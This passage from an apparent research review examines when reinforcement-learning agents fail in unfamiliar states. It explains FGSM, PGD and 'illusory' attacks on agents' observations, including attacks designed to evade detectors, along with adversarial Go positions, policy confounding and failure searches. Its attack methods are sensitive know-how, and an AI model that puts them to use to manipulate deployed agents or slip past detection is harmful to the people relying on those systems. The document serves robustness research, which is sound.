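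Since this exponent is below 1, the average loss per step approaches zero. Earlier guarantees for irreversible environments with a mentor required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result covers infinitely many states, but it weakens as the number of dimensions grows, as before, and the paper describes the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The paper also notes that exact distances amount to a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which nobody knows how to build. It suggests that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could help considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space one answer at a time.

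### Learning safely without a mentor

Other work relies on nearby states without giving the agent anyone to ask. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must stay above a threshold h. The agent can get a noisy measurement of r(s) by visiting s. It starts with a few states it knows are safe and has to work outwards from them.

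Turchetta and colleagues assume that r varies smoothly enough to be modelled by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that uses measurements at some states to estimate r at every other state, with a margin of error. They also assume that r is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L. If the measurements show that r(s′) is almost certainly at least l, then any state s at distance d(s, s′) is safe as long as l − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. For example, with L = 1 per metre, if r at one state is almost certainly at least 5 units above the threshold, every state within 5 metres is safe too. The agent visits a new state only if it passes this test, can be reached safely, and has a safe way back. With high probability, the agent explores everything that can be reached safely, to within a chosen accuracy, and never enters an unsafe state.

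The assumption here is that the safety value, r, is similar in neighbouring states. Local generalization instead compares two actions in the same state, and the agent in that model never learns how safe anything is. An agent that measures safety directly doesn't need a mentor, but r must change gradually and start to fall before the agent reaches danger. A sudden drop in r with no earlier change would violate the assumption.

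Turchetta and colleagues tested their method on a map of Mars, using a simulated rover that could climb slopes of up to 30°. In an area of 120 by 70 metres, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable part without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need for a way back soon got stuck, and random exploration attempted an unsafe slope. The test used less cautious settings than the theorem prescribes, so it is evidence that the method works on this terrain but does not demonstrate the formal guarantee. The conditions were also favourable, because locations were described by two map coordinates and the distance between them in metres has an obvious connection to slope.

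An agent may also have neither a mentor nor a way to measure danger in advance, but still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies this case. In each round, the agent either abstains and always receives a reward of 0, or acts and receives a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. When the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can make the average regret approach zero, at a rate that depends on how often the agent meets inputs far from its experience. Plaut proves that no algorithm can do this if every input is far from that experience, because the agent cannot safely find out when acting would bring a positive reward.

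## Are observations altered by an attacker close to familiar ones?

In 2017, two groups independently showed that a trained agent can fail when an attacker changes its observations by amounts too small to see. Huang and colleagues, whose Pong attacks illustrated the difference between norms, and Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, both used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from research on image classifiers. The altered observations are very close to familiar ones in norm, but they may not resemble anything the agent has seen, and the true states may not stay familiar as the attack continues.

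### How the fast gradient sign method works on a policy

Suppose a policy network takes a stack of Atari frames x as input and assigns each action a probability π(a|x). The attacker assumes that the most probable action, a*, is the right one, which is reasonable if the agent plays well. The attacker defines a loss, J = −log π(a*|x), which is near zero when the probability of a* is near one and rises as that probability falls.

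The next step is to compute the gradient of J. In training, one takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, but here the attacker holds the weights fixed and takes it with respect to the pixels. The result says, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the cost. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

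The agent receives x̃ in place of x, and the attacker repeats the calculation for the next observation.

The attack needs an extra step for a DQN, which estimates a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change in the pixels usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore use a softmax to convert the values into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. They use these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest value.

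A linear function shows why such small changes can be enough. Let g(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Moving each xᵢ by ε in the direction of wᵢ's sign changes g by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so every input adds to the effect. With 28,224 inputs, weights of equal size m and ε = 0.001, g changes by about 28m, which is 28 times the effect of turning one pixel from black to white. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in g is only √28,224 × 0.001 × m, or about 0.17m. The gradient attack is then 168 times as strong as random noise of the same size. Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks, though not linear, often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions.

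### The first experiments

Huang and colleagues trained agents on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten plays. In many cases, attacks with an L∞ limit of ε = 0.001, which change each pixel by at most that amount, cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. For the same ε, attacks with an L1 limit, which make large changes to a few pixels, did the most damage.

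The attacks also worked on agents whose networks the attacker could not inspect. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations for one policy and applied them to another that had started from different random weights or learned with a different algorithm. The damage was smaller but still large in most games. Failures caused by gaps in one agent's experience would be unlikely to carry over to an agent that had visited different states. The cause is more likely something the agents share, such as the look of the game or the network architecture, which was the same for all three algorithms.

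Kos and Song compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from single frames of 42 × 42 pixels. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. Noise with β up to 0.02 made little difference, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely damaged the agent's play. FGSM already succeeded at ε = 0.001. For 1,764 inputs, the linear argument predicts that FGSM has an advantage of √1,764 = 42, which is about the right size, although the comparison is rough because this noise could only brighten the picture. Yet under L1, a frame with harmless noise of β = 0.02 lies about ten times as far from the original as the attacked frame does, and under L2 and L∞ the ratio is even larger. Distance from the original in these norms therefore can't determine whether an observation is harmful.

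Kos and Song also varied when they altered frames. Altering only every tenth frame was not very effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. The ball moves during those frames, so the harmful direction must be much the same across neighbouring states. A third version altered a frame only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, usually just before it could score. It altered about 120 frames per game, compared with 125 for the version that altered only every tenth frame, and did far more harm.

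They also mapped the agent's choices around one frame, along the attack direction and a random direction at right angles to it. The map was a patchwork of different actions, and it looked even more broken up after the agent had retrained on altered frames, although the retrained agent withstood FGSM perturbations both larger and smaller than those it had practised on. A single frame is weak evidence, but it suggests that the retrained agent had not simply learned to treat all nearby frames alike.

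### The state the agent sees and the state it is in

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes these attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted false observations, such as all those within ε of s under L∞. At each step, the adversary picks ν(s) from B(s), the agent draws its action a from π(a|ν(s)), and the environment moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a).

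The true state is therefore still familiar at the first altered step, and only the agent's own wrong actions can make it unfamiliar later. Once π and ν are both fixed, they amount to a single policy, which does in state s what π would do in ν(s). The environment evolves exactly as it would with an unattacked agent that played badly. So every true state that occurs during the attack is valid in Sun and colleagues' sense, because some policy reaches it. How unfamiliar these states are depends on whether any version of the agent played that badly in training.

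A Pong agent losing 21–0 under attack probably moves through true states much like those from its first hours of training, even if its replay buffer discarded them long ago. Early in training, it lost nearly every point, and the game served the ball again after each one. A robot can fail in more ways, and an attacker might push it into postures it never took at any stage of training. Papers on these attacks usually report returns, which don't measure how far the true states drifted from familiar ones.

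Zhang and colleagues also give an example with only three states. When the agent is in the first state, the adversary shows it the second, and when the agent is in the second or third, the adversary shows it the first. A policy that is optimal without interference then takes the wrong action in every state and gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some. Every false observation is a real state of the environment, so an attack on observations doesn't have to use strange inputs if B(s) is large enough to include other real states.

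When B(s) is small, one can try to limit the harm by making the policy change little within it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest adversary reduces the expected discounted return by at most

α × max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where the maximum runs over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), D_TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest reward. No two returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities never change by more than about 1%. For a DQN, which always takes one definite action, the distance is either 0 or 1, and a single state in which the action can flip makes the bound useless. The theorem is more valuable as a reason to penalise such changes during training, which is how Zhang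 and colleagues use it.

### What stronger attacks and better training have changed

The penalty worked well against the attacks of 2020. Zhang and colleagues tested Atari agents with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step several times while keeping the total change within a limit of 1/255, or one shade of grey. An ordinary DQN's score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Agents trained with one version of the penalty scored 21, 23.7 and 1,006 in the same games under attack. Mixing attacked frames into training did not help in Pong, where the agent still lost 21–0.

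Newer attackers are themselves reinforcement-learning agents that plan over a whole episode. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) used six attacks on simulated robots, including two of this kind. They compared agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, with agents trained with their own robust method, BAR-PPO, which has the agent practise against an adversary that tries to change its action probabilities as much as possible. They trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median agent's return, averaged over 50 episodes.

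| Robot | L∞ limit | PPO, no attack | PPO, random noise | PPO, worst attack | BAR-PPO, no attack | BAR-PPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

The worst attack reduces the return of ordinary agents by 93% to 158% (returns can be negative) and that of robust agents by 34% to 64%, so robust training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Random noise under the same limit reduces the return of ordinary agents by at most 12%. This comparison of attacks with random noise gives much the same result for robots as Kos and Song's did in Pong eight years earlier.

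The Walker2d results also suggest that the true state matters. An attack that seeks the largest change of action at each step reduced the ordinary agent's score only slightly, to 4,507, while a learned attacker reduced it to 336. Both could change observations by at most 0.05, so the difference must come from which wrong actions they caused and when. This is consistent with the learned attacker steering the robot towards states from which the policy can't recover.

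The harm an attack does also depends on the task. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) attacked DQN, PPO and SAC agents (SAC is another standard algorithm) in a lunar-landing game with eight input numbers and a highway simulator with 25. It tried limits from 0 to 0.05 and divided the average return over this range by the return without attack, so 1 means no loss. In the landing game, PGD brought the SAC agent to 0.59 and FGSM brought the DQN agent to 0.79. On the highway, the lowest score of any undefended agent was 0.969. But the highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence, which may only mean that it did nearly the same thing whatever it observed. The study didn't include any robustly trained agents.

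### Do small perturbations leave the set of natural inputs?

An environment can produce only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network accepts. Researchers often picture this fraction as a manifold, a thin curved surface in a much larger space. Specialists in image classification have long disagreed about whether adversarial examples work because they leave this surface ("off-manifold") or whether networks fail just as readily on it ("on-manifold").

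There is a simple argument that attacks move observations off the manifold of familiar ones. If a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training frame, the first-layer weights on it never move from their random starting values under plain gradient descent, because the update to each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. These weights have no effect in normal play, because they always multiply zero. But FGSM shifts this pixel by ε like any other, and the random weights then affect the output. Atari networks apply the same weights to every part of the screen, so for them the argument concerns patterns of neighbouring pixels that never occur, not single pixels. In both cases, the network learns nothing about directions in which its training inputs never varied, and the attacker can use all of them.

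Sun and colleagues argue that norm-limited attacks on image-based agents often produce pictures outside the set that the environment can generate. They use an autoencoder's reconstruction error to estimate how unrealistic a picture is. In Freeway, they report an error of 3.45 for PGD with a limit of 1/255, and about 1.0 for their own attack, which uses a generative model to draw plausible false frames. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Their attack uses the same autoencoder to make its pictures more realistic, so its low score is partly built in. The PGD score must mostly reflect something other than distance to the nearest valid frame, such as the autoencoder's failure to rebuild fine detail, because a change of 1/255 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 moves an 84 × 84 frame by at most 84/255 ≈ 0.33 in L2. The PGD frame is therefore still very close to a valid one in L2 distance,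 but it almost certainly fails the stricter test of whether the game could draw it, because a patch of plain background now has a speckled pattern.

In an earlier paper from the group behind BAR-PPO, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that the true state and the altered observation usually have the same optimal action. They argue that in complex tasks the exceptions are rare enough to ignore. They prove that if the adversary may use only observations that share the true state's optimal action, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one. Zhang and colleagues had shown that without this restriction, a policy that is best in every state may not exist. On this account, an agent that fails under a small perturbation had all the information it needed and failed because of what its network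 learned.

The problem with this argument is that an observation has an optimal action only if the environment could be in the state it shows. The proof treats the states as a continuous region, which is natural for a robot described by angles and velocities. This fits Atari less well, because no game continues from a screen with a speckled background. The agent should arguably act as if the speckles weren't there, but that is a judgment about which differences matter, and the agent's training never covered it.

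The off-manifold account is also less convincing for robots than for pictures. If an attacker adds 0.05 to one of Hopper's joint angles, the result describes a slightly different posture, often one the robot could take. A single altered observation may therefore be a natural input, but a sequence of them is less likely to be. Under the laws of motion, the position and velocity at one step have to be consistent with the position at the next, and separate changes at each step break that consistency.

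### Detecting attacks over whole episodes

If attacked episodes look different from normal ones, a detector should be able to tell them apart. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on two simple balancing tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and on the robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. An existing detector, trained on unattacked episodes and set to a 3% false-alarm rate, caught conventional attacks nearly every time. Ten people with no background in the subject also recognised most conventional attacks on the balancing tasks from short videos.

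Since the test flags nearly all attacked episodes and only 3% of normal ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions of episodes must be at least about 0.97. But that distance reflects everything the victim observes during an episode. A falling pole produces unusual observations even when nobody alters them, so some of the distance may come from the true states rather than the false readings, and a test on whole episodes can't show how much.

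Detecting an attack is also much easier than responding to one usefully. Mohan and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags statistical outliers among recent observations and replaces each with the last observation it accepted. Under FGSM, the DQN agent in the landing game fell from 0.79 without the detector to −2.0 with it. The SAC agent on the highway, which the attacks had not harmed, fell to between 0.15 and 0.17. Sudden changes can be normal in a control task, and an agent that keeps receiving an old observation can't react to them. Better detectors would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the result shows that unusual inputs aren't a reliable sign of tampering.

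### When the false observations are ordinary

Franzmeyer and colleagues then built attacks that are hard to detect. An illusory attack minimises the victim's reward while keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between normal and attacked episodes, as the victim observes them, below a limit. This divergence is the average, over normal episodes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an episode's probability without the attack and its probability with it. The total variation distance between normal and attacked episodes is at most the square root of half this divergence. A limit of 0.02 therefore keeps the distance to at most 0.1, so no detector can flag attacked episodes more than 10 percentage points more often than normal ones.

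Their simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the victim has to choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees A two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over many games. A more careful attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half of the time when the state is B. The victim then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, exactly as it would without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so this attack does slightly less damage, but it can't be detected from the observations.

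In the longer tasks, a "perfect" illusory attack gives the victim a false starting state, chosen by using a symmetry of the environment. It then computes each later observation by applying the environment's real dynamics to the false state and the victim's own action. Although the real system follows a different trajectory, the victim's observations have the same distribution as without an attack, so they are as familiar as possible when measured by visitation. The attacker has to know the dynamics, and the experiments used low-dimensional states, not images. Franzmeyer and colleagues' main version instead learns the false observations, under a limit on their size. It did less damage than conventional attacks, but more once they counted detected episodes as harmless. The paper's human test had only ten participants and two tasks.

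Sun and colleagues built an approximate counterpart for images, called SHIFT, in two versions. SHIFT-O generates a false frame from the true history, for example by removing a pedestrian from a street scene. SHIFT-I generates it from the frames already shown to the victim, so a driving agent may see itself pass a crosswalk that it has not yet reached. In Pong, SHIFT-I lowered the scores of six agents, five of them with published defences, to −20.6 or below. One of the five was trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which had kept an agent at a perfect score of 21 under PGD. In Freeway, an agent with a denoising defence chose a different action in 3% of steps under PGD with a limit of 15/255, and in 51% under SHIFT-I.

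SHIFT's frames are only approximately realistic. When the SHIFT-O version removes a pedestrian, the person vanishes between one frame and the next. The SHIFT-I version produces frames that are consistent with one another, but a single true frame would reveal the attack. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that changes the meaning of the scene, is consistent with the victim's earlier observations and stays close to the true state.

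| Attack | Close to the true state? | Could the environment produce the observation? | Does it fit what the victim saw before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small L∞ perturbation of Atari frames | Yes | Almost never | Yes, apart from the noise |
| SHIFT-O | Mostly | Approximately | Not always |
| SHIFT-I | Often not | Approximately | Mostly |
| Perfect illusory attack | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

Slightly perturbed images are close to familiar observations in norm but have almost no probability under the training distribution. With robots, a single altered reading may be ordinary, and only the sequence of readings may be unusual. Illusory attacks reverse the usual pattern, because they produce observations that the agent often encounters but that can be far from the true state. An agent that fails under a perfect illusory attack hasn't generalized badly, because it acts correctly for the state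 it appears to be in, and no policy that relies on the same observations could detect the attack.

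## Do agents fail in real states only slightly different from familiar ones?

A slightly perturbed Atari frame is usually an image the game can't produce, so an agent that fails on it might still handle every real state well. A more direct test puts the agent in a slightly unusual state of the game and shows it that state accurately, without an opponent trained to exploit the agent. Go programs, an Atari agent, simulated robots and a simulated football team have all failed such tests, sometimes in states that differ from familiar ones by one or two stones or a single line on the screen. But some of these states are close to familiar ones only if we ignore how the agent reached them.

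### Go positions with one or two extra stones

Lan and colleagues looked for blunders in positions made by adding one stone, or one of each colour, to positions from recorded games. Each added stone had to be meaningless, which meant that it changed their examiner's estimate of the winning probability by at most 0.1. They also placed stones only inside territory that already clearly belonged to one side, where another stone is usually a wasted move.

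The attacks targeted four Go programs: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI. Each has a neural network that gives a probability for every move and estimates the chance of winning. The programs normally combine this network with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits is how many positions the search examines before each move.

An attack on the choice of move succeeds if the victim plays well on the original board and badly on the edited one. By the examiner's estimate, the victim's move must lower its chance of winning by at most 0.15 on the original board and by at least 0.5 on the edited one. The original move must also still be good on the edited board, and the new move must be bad on the original one, so that a person can check the error by comparing the two moves. A separate attack targets the victim's estimate of its chance of winning. It succeeds if that estimate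 is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board and differs from it by at least 0.5 on the edited one.

In one example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits finds this move. After Lan and colleagues add two useless stones, at B19 and P1, KataGo plays at E11 instead, which saves four black stones and gives up much more territory than it gains.

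Without search, all four programs were vulnerable. Lan and colleagues attacked 99 games played by professionals and strong programs, and counted an attack as successful if they found at least one suitable position in the game. By adding up to two stones, they made the programs choose a badly wrong move in 92% to 97% of games and misjudge the chance of winning in 98% to 100%. They measured the effect of search only for KataGo, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

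| KataGo's visits | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, one stone | Wrong estimate, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo with 50 visits plays a losing move in 58% of these games. In the detailed results, 58% (11 of 19 games) is the rate of wrong estimates, and wrong moves occur in 68% (13 of 19). Search helps, since at 50 visits a single added stone caused a wrong move in only 4 games. Fifty visits is also few compared with the examiner's 800.

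These are percentages of games, not positions, and the attack could choose from about 600,000 edited positions per game. It had to try about 128,000 positions per game on average to find wrong moves by KataGo without search. So most games contain a failure within two stones of a position that actually occurred, but nearly all of the edited positions that the attack tried were harmless. Tests on randomly chosen positions would probably miss such failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) similarly argues that standard tests of reinforcement-learning agents are very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures.

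Three amateur players checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They agreed after a short look that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion. They could see that the victim's new move was wrong in every case where it had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had used search. For the other 30%, we have to rely on the examiner.

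### The moves that led to the position

KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board. To add one stone of each colour, Lan and colleagues append two moves to the game record. If it is Black's turn in the original position, the new record shows Black wasting a move in settled territory, White wasting one in reply, and Black to move again. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that this input is unrealistic because it implies that the victim itself chose a poor move on its previous turn.

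The objection is a good one. In the example above, Black passes up the chance to kill a group, and White then does nothing to save it. Such exchanges must be very rare in self-play between strong versions of a program. Adding a single stone is no more natural, because a player would then have to pass in the middle of the game to keep the same player to move.

Whether the history is also close to a familiar one depends on how closeness is measured. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, receives the eight most recent positions, with one grid of 361 points for each player's stones in each position. If there are no captures, adding two moves changes about two points per position, or about 16 of 5,776 values. The whole input is therefore very close to the original in the number of changed values, but far out of distribution in its probability under self-play.

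Lan and colleagues found that the programs depend too heavily on the last move. In the same example, KataGo's network finds the right move even without search if its input lists White's earlier move at E3 as the latest one, with the same stones on the board. They also averaged the network's move probabilities over the actual move history and a reordered one that ends with earlier moves. For KataGo without search, this reduced the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%, and that of the attack with up to two stones from 100% to 89%.

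The history therefore explains some of the failures, but we can't tell how many from this experiment, because the strange history still made up half of the average and the reordered one still put the useless moves only a few turns back. A better test would give each edited board a history in which both extra stones made sense when the players placed them.

Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can force the victim to play a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This is a reason to doubt that adding stones is a practical attack, but it is irrelevant to how well the program understands the position.

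The best move in Go depends only on the board and whose turn it is, apart from rules against repeating a position. The last move is still a useful hint, because good moves are often responses to the previous one. A network that trains on its own games can learn to rely on this hint, since those games contain few positions where it is badly misleading.

### Cues that work only on the agent's usual path

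*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a general way that agents come to depend on such hints, called policy confounding. In its main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the other end. It gains 1 for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 for reaching the wrong goal and 0.1 for each step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it needs to. But once it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can work out the right goal from its location, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

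Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one path to the other. An agent that has forgotten the signal can no longer choose the correct goal. The agent could have reached the same situation in the original maze by walking from one path to the other.

Their formal definition compares arriving in a state with being put there. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's internal representation keeps. The policy π confounds this representation if, for some state s and action a,

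R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the probabilities of what happens next differ in the same way. The left side is the reward when the agent got to s by following its policy. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the variables in Φ(s) by hand, so everything that Φ leaves out can take any value. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1.

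A second maze shows that the problem doesn't depend on memory. The agent observes eight binary digits, seven for its column and one for its row. Its best path never enters the bottom row, so it can ignore the last digit. If a barrier then forces it into the bottom row, the agent performs badly, even though its observation differs from a familiar one in only one digit, the smallest possible difference. Because the network has learned to ignore that digit, its activations may barely change, and a detector that looks for unusual activations could miss the failure.

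Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents on three such mazes, with ten runs each. PPO's score in the altered mazes first rose with its score in the original, then fell once the agent had settled on one path. So the agent could handle these states partway through training but lost the ability as its experience narrowed, which means that a trained agent can fail even in states it encountered during training.

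DQN also learns from older experience, and it still did well in the altered mazes. But when Suau and colleagues cut its replay buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, its performance also declined in the maze with the signal. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that maze, but random actions weren't enough in another, where the agent must collect a key before going to a door. Suau and colleagues designed the mazes to produce this effect, so the results show how it works but not how common it is in larger tasks.

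### An Atari game with one line already filled in

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a DQN that plays the Atari game Amidar from pixels. The player walks along a grid of lines, scoring the first time it covers each segment, and must avoid five enemies. In the original game, every game starts from the same position, but Witty and colleagues built a copy that let them change it.

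They divide states by how the trained agent could get to them. On-policy states are those it reaches in normal play. Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach but some other policy would. Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach from the usual start, although the game could continue normally from them. An off-policy state may be familiar from earlier in training, but the agent has certainly never visited an unreachable state, though that state may still be near-familiar.

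In their first example, Witty and colleagues filled in one of the 88 line segments before the game began. This put the agent slightly closer to completing the level, but its score fell about tenfold. They also tried adding a segment, filling in up to four, removing or moving enemies, and starting the player somewhere else. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting points. It mostly stood still, and often lost without covering any segments.

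Agents trained on the changed games from the beginning earned 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with random starting points, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the original agent's failures. This comparison is less informative for games with fewer enemies, where even an agent trained on them earned only 14%. The original agent also overestimated its future reward in the unfamiliar states, so its predictions were little help in detecting the failures.

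Witty and colleagues then compared the network's last-layer activations for the changed states with those for training states, and found the largest distances for the changes that did the most harm. A board with one filled segment is therefore close to a familiar one by the number of changed lines, but it can be far away in the victim's embedding. We would expect the reverse in the maze where the agent ignores one digit. Neither distance alone can identify all the states in which an agent will fail.

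Agents that started each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the ordinary agent in the changed games and in positions taken from human play, although they had never visited the unreachable states either. *Explore-Go* (2024) suggests that this kind of practice can help because an agent that learns the right action in more of the states it can reach is less likely to depend on a coincidence in its training, such as a background colour that always appears with one task. In Amidar, though, longer training slightly worsened performance in the changed games.

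### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), by Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, three members of the Go team, tested whether agents controlling simulated robots can continue from states that other agents reach. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four robots. One agent made 200 runs, and they picked five states from each of the best 100. Another agent then took control in those states, and it counted as failing if the robot fell. The first agent could almost always continue from the same states, so a fall was usually avoidable.

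| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another PPO agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another SAC agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

These failure rates are for agents trained on the same task with the same algorithm, differing only in their random seeds. The rates depend heavily on the robot. Ant has four legs and rarely falls, while Humanoid has to balance on two.

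Most of these states are probably not close to familiar ones. Different agents hold the robot's upper body in different postures, and when Lan, Zhang and Hsieh used t-SNE to plot the states of six Humanoid agents in two dimensions, the agents' clusters hardly overlapped. This method preserves which points are neighbours but not how far apart the clusters are, so the plot indicates distance only roughly. Training agents to handle small changes in observations did not solve the problem. Humanoid agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty still fell in 63% of the states taken from ordinary PPO agents, compared with 82% for other ordinary PPO agents. On Walker2d, agents trained with a related robust method failed slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents, at 75% against 70%.

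*Breaking Habits* (2025), which continues the work on policy confounding, treats the relay results as evidence of policy confounding. An agent that always holds one posture never has to learn how to balance from another. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh's proposed remedy is consistent with this explanation. Starting some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training reduced SAC's failure rate by more than a factor of three in most settings.

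The agents' value estimates gave some warning of failure. On Humanoid, SAC's average estimate of future reward was 590 in its own states. In states from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it fell. The estimates varied widely around these averages, so a threshold on the estimate would still misclassify many states.

### Searching for bad starting positions

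An unfamiliar starting position doesn't by itself defeat a well-trained agent. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) studied TiZero, a system trained for 45 days to control a team in an 11-a-side football simulator. When they placed the players and the ball at random, TiZero was still stronger than all 51 policies they compared it with (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots), so they had to search for its weaknesses.

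Their method, MADRID, divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps the worst starting position found so far for each cell and comparison policy. It repeatedly picks a stored position, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and tests the result. A goal counts as 1 for the side that scores and −1 for the other. If V(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from a given start, the score of a position is

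V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

A positive score means that the weaker reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent. This comparison excludes positions that are bad for any team.

MADRID found high-scoring positions all over the field. In about 90% of them, a weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within 128 steps (a full game lasts 3,000). TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles, and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, highlights the weak finishing and the offside errors.

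The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four games per test in a simulator with random outcomes. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy averages also keeps some that were high by chance. The videos of repeated mistakes, such as the offside passes, are better evidence than the exact rates. The study also doesn't measure how much the positions differ from those in TiZero's training. They come from random placements, so the exact arrangement of 20 players is almost certainly new, but an offside teammate or a narrow shooting angle is an ordinary part of football.

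An experiment with chess models helps separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of deliberate search. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested models trained to continue records of chess games, not to earn a reward. An attacker played legal moves as White and won if the model replied with an illegal one. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, in games that began with openings from the training data, random moves succeeded in 11% of games. Playing the move the model gave the lowest probability succeeded in about 7%, and playing the move that made an illegal reply most likely succeeded in about 39%.

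Balogh and Jelasity then replaced the familiar openings with 30 random moves by each player. All three attacks succeeded more often from these unfamiliar positions, at 50%, 37% and 86%, but their order stayed the same. Aiming for the least likely moves was still no better than moving at random. When the model also chose White's moves, with any illegal ones corrected, it still gave an illegal reply in 29% of games that began with a familiar opening. This is more than when White moved at random from such openings, perhaps because a player who moves at random loses quickly and leaves the model fewer turns to make a mistake.

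## Do adversarial opponents in simulated robot games create unfamiliar states?

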